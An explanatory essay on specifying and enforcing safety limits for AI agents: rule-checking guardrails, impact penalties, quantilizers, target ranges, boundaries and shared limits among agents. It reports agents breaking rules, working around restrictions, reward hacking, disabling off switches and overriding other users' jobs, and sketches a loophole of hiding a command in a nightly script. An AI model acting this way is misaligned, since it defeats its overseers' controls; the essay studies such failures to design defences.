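rule @new_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_confirmed_payee
enforce user_inspection
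end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before each transfer, the system checks whether the user has confirmed the payee, and if not, it asks the user to approve the transfer. It could instead stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider, though reconsidering again relies on the model's judgement.

Somebody has to write the code that evaluates each predicate. AgentSpec's examples include `obstacle_distance_leq(n)`, which compares a distance with a number, and `contains_sensitive_info`, which may require understanding a whole email. Both look equally simple in a rule, so a reader cannot tell from it how reliable each check is.

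Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. It stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household robot tasks, and all traffic violations in the self-driving scenarios tested. Each check took milliseconds.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". The rules can refer to earlier tool calls, their results and the current contents of a database. Software translates each rule into logic, and an SMT solver checks whether the agent's next call would break it.

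Agent-C makes this check while the language model is writing the call. If the call would break a rule, the system goes back and generates a different one, until it finds a permitted call or reaches a retry limit. This requires access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which companies with closed models do not provide. For those models, Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for another.

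Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge. The tests simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the average rate of compliance with the rules for several open-weight models, and the share of shop tasks that one of them, Qwen3-32B, completed:

| Guardrail | Compliance, average of open-weight models | Shop tasks completed by Qwen3-32B |
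|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Stronger models also broke rules. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, which its instructions forbade. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human employee.

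Agent-C raised the share of completed tasks from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, since a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. Blocking a call can also help an agent finish the task. An agent that has to identify the customer first can do so and then continue, much as one of the weaker models did behind Baheri and Wei's shield.

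Ray also lists systems based on *privilege control*, which specify which tools an agent may use and with which inputs. For example, a rule might let the payment agent use its payment tool only for suppliers on a list and for amounts up to €200.

In other systems, a language model reads the policy and writes a program that checks the agent's actions. Such guard code can express almost any rule, but somebody has to check that it expresses the right one. Wang and colleagues object that one of these systems, GuardAgent, requires manual work for each new agent. Some developers also use software to prove that the guard code meets a formal specification. This can rule out programming errors but not mistakes in the specification.

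Ng and colleagues prefer formal rules to training because a trained model optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want. They accept that agents can exploit formal rules too, but argue that developers can see the resulting violations and fix them within hours, while a trained model's failures stay hidden. This argument holds only if the log shows that something went wrong. Suppose an agent needs approval to run commands but may edit files. Without breaking any rule, it could write a command into a script that another program runs every night, and the log would show an ordinary edit.

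Agents do look for such routes. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Whoever writes the rules should therefore expect an agent to find and use gaps in them, which a cruise control would never do because it only adjusts a car's speed.

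### How faithful are the translations?

Kamath and colleagues' examples show how easily a formal rule can depart from the original policy. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The formal rule for opening an order requires an earlier successful search by email address, and requires that the order exists and belongs to that customer. The policy does not mention ownership, but the rule would be of little use without it. The rule also leaves out names and postcodes, so on its own it would block a customer identified that way.

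A second policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal rule accepts a refund if the payment method matches the original or its identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation. But the rule would also accept somebody else's gift card, and the refund would go through unless the refund tool itself rejected it. Agent-C defines compliance as satisfying the formal rules, so an agent could comply perfectly and still send a refund to the wrong person.

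Kamath and colleagues report that the best language models can also translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules. Wang and colleagues measured how well rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, worked in AgentSpec. For household robots, 95.6% of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of all hazardous actions. o1's rules also caught 87.3% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. With only eight scenarios, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

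Today's models would probably write better rules, but the robot result points to the risk of leaving a rule out. A rule that blocks too much annoys the user, who will ask for a correction, while a missing rule goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

These tests measure whether the rules prevent harm, not whether they match an instruction. For example, a rule that forbids all use of the stove would prevent every fire caused by leaving it on, but it would be a bad translation of "never leave the stove on unattended". To test whether a formal rule matches an instruction, people could label example runs as permitted or forbidden, and a program could check whether the rule gives the same labels.

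The instruction "never pay a new payee before the user has confirmed" clearly allows the agent to pay a new payee after the user confirms, but not before. It is less clear whether the agent may pay into a new bank account if the payee changes accounts after the user confirms. If people disagree about this case, the instruction is incomplete, and no translation of it can be called correct.

Software can help find such cases. If two language models translate the same instruction independently, a solver can often find a run that one version permits and the other forbids, and the user can decide which is right. This does not help if both translations contain the same mistake. Ammann's plan for ARIA's programme includes similar tools, which would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification.

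### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A faithful translation still leaves some numbers to be chosen, and the most important is often the risk budget. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if they reduce this to one in a billion. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, that would reduce fatal accidents from about 300 a year to about one every three years. Standards for airbags and aircraft inspired the lower figure, which is an assumption about public opinion by a company that sells the technology.

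As with aircraft, testing cannot realistically confirm such a low rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that confirming a rate of one in a billion would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software. This is their main reason for wanting a formal model.

The acceptable risk also depends on where an agent works. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adjusts doses of medication by itself. A hospital may consider this unsafe, while a research laboratory may allow it in order to speed up experiments. A developer would then need to set different limits for each.

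When the people affected disagree, somebody has to combine their views. Ammann's plan includes research on how groups can deliberate about acceptable risks, and on mathematical bargaining methods that work even when people's preferences are only partly known. The plan does not specify which method to use. The best-known bargaining method, John Nash's, selects the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement.

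Suppose a company and its customers negotiate over the share $q$ of refunds that an agent may pay without a human check. Without an agreement, people check every refund. In thousands of euros, the company would save $100q$. The customers would gain $40q$ from faster refunds but lose $60q^2$ through errors, which grow faster because the agent would start with the simplest cases. The company would like $q = 1$, while the customers would do best with $q = 1/3$. Nash's method maximises

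$$100q\,(40q - 60q^2)$$

which gives $q = 4/9$, so the agent may pay 44% of refunds unchecked.

The result depends on what the parties report. If the customers claimed that errors would cost them $80q^2$, the method would give exactly the one third that they prefer. The method also ignores anyone left out of the bargaining, such as employees who would lose their jobs. A bargaining formula can make the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide who takes part and how to check their claims. Ammann hopes that the resulting specifications will be close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, but the research has not yet achieved this.

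For risks to the public, the decision is also political. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

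The committee also says that a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm may be necessary. RSS began with a similar duty, the duty of care, and had to add a response time, an acceleration limit and two braking limits before a computer could check even the distance between two cars. A duty to prevent harm would have to be turned into checkable limits in the same way for each type of agent. Parliament could set the highest acceptable risk of a fatal accident, but it is unlikely to decide whether a client's price list is confidential. The agent's user will usually have to decide that, and may have written only a one-sentence instruction.

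## Harms outside the written limits, and groups of agents

Even a long instruction leaves most possible harms unmentioned. Suppose the user asks the payment agent to cut next month's costs as far as it can, and the agent may not spend more than €500 or delete the last copy of a file. Cancelling the home insurance saves €60 and breaks neither rule. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the cheapest is likely to find this one, because neglecting something the rules don't mention is often cheaper than taking care of it.

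Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds. Some have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In one, the agent earns rewards by stepping onto arrow tiles, and the designer wants it to complete laps of a track. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow tile, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Its hidden score was 13, compared with an estimated maximum of about 45. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48, slightly above that estimate.

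The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures could be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below 48. They also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models could already earn some reward at the start of training, and they settled into that behavior before finding a safer one.

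An agent can also score well by accident. In a test environment for whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect.

### Penalties for changing the world

The user could add a rule about insurance, but only after thinking of it. An *impact penalty* instead discourages large changes of any kind. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

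$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent should still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but walk around a vase that stands on the shortest path.

One way to measure the deviation is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Let $R(x;y)$ be the highest probability of ever reaching state $y$ from state $x$. The penalty $1 - R(s;s')$ is then 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* counts all the states that the agent has put out of reach:

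$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\{R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\}$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. A discounted version also penalises making states slower to reach.

Suppose a folder contains two files without backups. Each file either exists or is gone, so there are four possible states, and the agent can initially reach all of them. After it deletes one file, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. After it deletes both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75.

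This is still a poor measure of what the user loses. With ten files, deleting the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and deleting the tenth adds 0.001, because few states are left to lose by then. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but then someone has to specify which states those are.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

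$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, one auxiliary goal might be to recover from a fire and another to build up savings. If the agent does nothing, it could achieve 100 on each. If it cancels the insurance, it could achieve 20 on the first and 106 on the second. The changes add up to 86, and dividing by 200 gives a penalty of 0.43$\lambda$.

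The designer in this example thought of fires, but Turner and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that random auxiliary goals can work too. An action that ruins the prospects for many arbitrary goals probably also ruins them for the right one, even if nobody has written it down. In one grid world, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

### What to compare the world with

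The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

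The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The table shows whether agents with the discounted relative reachability penalty behaved as intended. In the third test, the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it.

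| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\beta$ for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden performance. The results therefore show what each penalty can achieve when someone already knows the right behaviour, and a user who has not thought of the insurance cannot tune $\beta$ that way.

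Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five grid worlds. With a stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the world, AUP passed all five tests. In one, the agent could disable its off switch before a shutdown. Agents penalised only for losing abilities disabled the switch, since staying on takes no ability away. Full AUP also penalises gains, so its agent let the shutdown happen. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent penalised for gains may also avoid improvements that people want.

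The model-free version of AUP failed this test because it looked only one step ahead. Disabling the switch now instead of at the next step changed the agent's attainable reward for staying on by just 1. Measured against actually being shut down, the change would have been 250 at the discount factor used. Comparing longer simulated futures solves this, but it requires a model of the world, which introduces errors.

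Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty relative to that baseline ignores coffee spilled along the way. Similarly, if the home insurance renews only when the agent confirms it, the agent incurs no penalty for letting it lapse.

Exact relative reachability is also far too expensive outside grid worlds. With a million states, there are a trillion pairs to compare.

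Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each proposed action $a$ and a cautious default action $a_0$. The penalty is the sum of the differences, $\sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$. After each action, the system adjusts the weight of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

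Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell_t$ is the observed loss, for example 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the accepted rate. Adding up these updates over $T$ actions gives an average loss of $\alpha + (\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. If the agent always chooses the default once $\lambda$ is high enough, and the default does no harm, $\lambda$ stays bounded. In the long run, the average loss is therefore at or below $\alpha$, even against an adversary.

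In tests on a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do damage, and the rate of violations closely matched the target. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and $\lambda$ rises only after harm has occurred. Somebody also has to notice the harm, so the agent can let an insurance policy lapse every year if nobody counts the lapse as a loss.

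### Quantilizers

Another way to avoid extreme plans is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. The trusted distribution might describe what a careful human employee would do.

Let $p(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$. The quantilizer discards all but the best fraction $q$ and scales up what is left by $1/q$, so it chooses $a$ with a probability $P_q(a)$ of at most $p(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that $a$ causes, the expected harm is

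$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

Expected harm is thus at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. The proof works for every $c$, so nobody has to know what the harms are. If the employee's plans would ruin the user one time in a million and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's plans would do so at most one time in 10,000.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, reports that no other strategy with this limit on harm is more useful. A more useful strategy would have to give some action a probability above $p(a)/q$, and it would exceed the limit if all the harm came from that action.

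The bound protects against plans that people would hardly ever make, but much less against bad plans that they make fairly often. Suppose one in 200 of the employee's savings plans cancels the insurance, and these plans save the most. With $q = 0.01$, they make up half of the best 1%, so the quantilizer cancels the insurance half the time.

Long sequences of choices cause a different problem. Suppose an agent sends six emails and chooses one of ten sending times for each. A human would pick the times at random, so each possible sequence has a probability of one in a million. One sequence spells out the user's six-digit PIN to a thief who is watching, and a flaw in the agent's utility function favours those times. If the agent quantilizes each email separately with $q = 0.1$, it keeps only the top-ranked time for each and is certain to reveal the PIN. Each choice stays within the limit of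 ten times its probability under the human's distribution, but these factors multiply, so the whole sequence becomes a million times likelier.

If the agent ranks whole sequences instead, the chance of revealing the PIN is at most one in 100,000. It then has to make all six choices in advance, or choose among complete policies for responding to whatever happens. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for choosing policies in finite models when the unknown harm is a sum of penalties at individual steps. The PIN example fits that form only if the state records all earlier sending times.

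The source of the trusted distribution is also a problem. In practice a developer would train a model to imitate people, and such a model often gives a small probability to actions people would never take. If it gives one of these actions a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may choose that action 1% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a similar problem in agents that developers penalise for straying from an imitation model. It recommends a pessimistic imitator, which follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do" and asks for help when it is unsure. People may then have to keep answering its questions indefinitely.

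A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. For moderate values of $q$, sampling is enough. A system can draw 1,000 plans from the trusted distribution, rank them, and pick one of the best ten at random, so no plan's probability exceeds 100 times its trusted probability. Small values of $q$ need far more samples.

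Many developers already use a less cautious relative of this method, best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most $N\,p(a)$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-$N$ is vulnerable when the score is accurate only for typical answers. The paper's method lowers the scores of unusual answers, which helps if the system can recognise them and if harmful answers tend to be unusual.

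### Target ranges instead of maxima

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues for giving AI agents *homeostatic* goals, named after the processes that keep an animal's body stable. An agent that maximises savings always has a reason to save one more euro. An agent with a homeostatic goal tries to keep a quantity within limits and has no reason to increase it further once it is there, just as Ashby's animals have no reason to raise their blood sugar once it is within its limits.

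If variable $x_i$ should stay between $l_i$ and $u_i$, a simple homeostatic objective is

$$U = -\sum_i \max\{0,\ l_i - x_i,\ x_i - u_i\}^2$$

Suppose the payment agent should keep the account between €1,000 and €2,000. At €1,500, the agent gains nothing by saving more. Squaring each variable's deviation from its range makes the agent attend to the largest deviation first, because one variable that is two units out of range adds 4 to the penalty, while two variables that are each one unit out add a total of 2.

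An agent with target ranges can still have reasons for extreme behaviour. If there is a 0.1% chance that unexpected bills will push the balance out of range, the agent can gain by reducing that risk, perhaps by blocking every payment it does not control. The designer also has to list the variables, so the insurance is protected only if one of them includes it.

Language models also have trouble following such goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave them simple tasks, such as harvesting a renewable resource or keeping several quantities near their targets. The models understood the goals and often behaved well for many steps, but then drifted into ignoring the targets or maximising one quantity at the expense of the others.

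Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models were not just losing track, because their failures looked like those of runaway optimisers. In some failures, a model repeatedly imitated its own earlier actions, so a habit of copying the transcript could explain part of the drift. The first version of the study used two small models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Even so, a user who wants the balance to stay in range should have a program check it rather than rely on an instruction.

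### Boundaries between agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes starting from boundaries that already exist, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a firewall or a national border. Harm could then mean crossing the boundary of a person or institution without consent. Dalrymple has also looked to such boundaries for a way to specify safety without listing everything people value.

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a boundary as an approximate *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside and outside of a system. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the idea with a diagram in which a person and the environment, separated by the boundary, each influence their own future.

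For a small firm, let $V$ be its private records and decisions, $P$ its inbox, $A$ its outgoing messages and payments, and $E$ the rest of the world. The outside should affect the firm only through its inbox. Critch measures violations of this as *infiltration*:

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\ I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

The mutual information $I$ is how much someone who already knows $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ would learn from $E_t$ about the firm's next internal state and actions. Agg is some way of combining the steps. If a hacker tosses a coin and writes the result directly into the firm's records, the infiltration in that step is one bit. An *exfiltration* measure does the same for information that leaves the firm without passing through its outgoing messages.

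Persuasion is a hard case because it uses the proper channel. A fraudulent email that persuades an employee to make a payment arrives through the inbox, so its infiltration is zero, just as it is for an honest invoice. Forbidding deception would require defining which messages people would consent to receive, which is as hard as defining confidential information.

Pollution shows that bits are a poor measure of harm. If a factory releases exactly the same dose of poison every day, the dose is predictable and adds no information, so infiltration can be zero however many people fall ill. If the dose varies, infiltration may be positive, but it may also be positive for harmless smoke from a neighbour's barbecue. Banning every crossing would forbid nearly all activity, so somebody has to set thresholds. Some crossings are welcome even without consent, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient.

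Boundaries are easiest to enforce where access controls already exist. A gate can often check the rule "never change records in an account whose owner has not granted access", and the rule covers harms the user never thought of. It would not protect the insurance, because the user has authorised the agent to manage it.

### Agents that share a limit

So far each limit has applied to one agent. Suppose ten colleagues each have a payment agent with a cap of €500, and all the agents draw on a department account that holds €3,000. Every agent can stay within its cap while together they try to spend €5,000. The agents can overdraw the account even if each one checks the balance first. If €200 is left and two agents check at the same moment, each may then pay €150, and the two payments together overdraw the account by €100.

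The department could give each agent a quota of €300, which keeps total spending within the limit but leaves money unused when one agent needs €400 and the others need nothing. It could also send all payments through one gate, which handles them one at a time and keeps a running total.

Agents can also interfere with each other while trying to help. Suppose an agent keeps an account at €1,000 by adding any shortfall from a reserve and returning any excess. If the account is €100 short, one agent corrects it in a single step. Two agents acting at the same time each add €100, and the account then alternates forever between €100 over and €100 short. With three agents, the deviation doubles at each step, going from −€100 to €200, −€400 and €800. Ashby made the general point that stable systems can become unstable when joined.

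Engineers handle such interactions with *assume-guarantee contracts*. Each component must meet a guarantee $G_i$ as long as an assumption $A_i$ about its surroundings holds. The contracts are compatible if the guarantees of the other components imply each $A_i$. Induction over time then shows that every guarantee continues to hold. If every guarantee has held so far, every assumption has too, so every component meets its guarantee for one more step. In the account example, each of the three agents could guarantee to correct at most a third of any deviation, assuming the others do the same.

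In a line of cars, each car keeps a following distance that guarantees it won't hit the car in front, assuming that car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². So every car with another behind it must also guarantee never to brake harder than that. A car that crashes into an obstacle stops more abruptly, which breaks its guarantee to the car behind.

When guarantees can fail, their risks add up. If each of ten agents has a 99% chance of keeping its guarantee for a month, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%. Many agents will also interact with others whose owners have never agreed to a contract.

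### "Worse Together"

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two arrangements for teams: a separate agent for each user, and a single *coordinator* agent that serves everyone. The study ran five models in 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a fully booked clinic and group orders. The table shows each arrangement's results when team members could message each other. The figures are percentages of the best achievable value or, for the clinic, the share of urgent cases handled successfully.

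| Task | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

These experiments measured how well agents used a scarce resource, not whether they broke a safety limit. They still show that agents can serve the group badly when each tries to help its own user. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. A Claude model decided what counted as consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

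*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a different failure, in which agents leave capacity unused even though they share evidence that it has grown.

Communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without direct messages and 70% with them in comparable runs, perhaps because all agents could already read shared patient notes. In group orders, the relevant request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's context before the agent committed the order in only 47–67% of cases.

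Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each of most of these problems. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator. For group orders, they reran failed cases. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 46% of their cases when nothing was changed, and in 73% when a server check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. General house rules against overriding others helped less, and the agents continued to break them.

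The server check is a small runtime filter on the shared resource, so it works even when the agents belong to strangers, but someone has to control that resource. A shop can refuse an order until an agent has read its messages, but nobody can impose a similar check on agents that happen to email the same supplier.

### Can a simple regulator bound a capable agent?

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* (1956), in his words "only variety can destroy variety", seems to imply that no simple gate can control a more capable agent. Suppose a regulator faces $D$ possible disturbances and has $R$ possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Some response must then be used for at least $D/R$ disturbances, each with a different outcome, so there are at least $D/R$ outcomes.

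If an agent can come up with a million plans and a gate can only allow or block them, the law would give at least 500,000 outcomes. It would be surprising if none were harmful.

But the law's condition does not hold for a gate that blocks, because blocking any of the million plans has the same outcome: the plan does not take effect. The user also does not need one particular outcome, only one within the limits. An agent with a €500 prepaid card can spend the money in countless ways, but it cannot spend more than €500. The regulator does not have to match the agent's ingenuity if it can restrict what the agent can do.

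The law matters again when the gate must let useful actions through. A gate that cannot distinguish a harmful email from a harmless one must allow both or block both, and a more capable agent is better at finding harmful emails that look harmless. The designer can avoid having to detect such emails by allowing fewer kinds of action. Suppose the agent may send a supplier only one of ten fixed replies, at fixed times. Each reply carries at most one decimal digit of information, so leaking a ten-digit account number takes at least ten replies, however capable the agent is. But the ten replies may not include an answer for a supplier who asks why an invoice is late.
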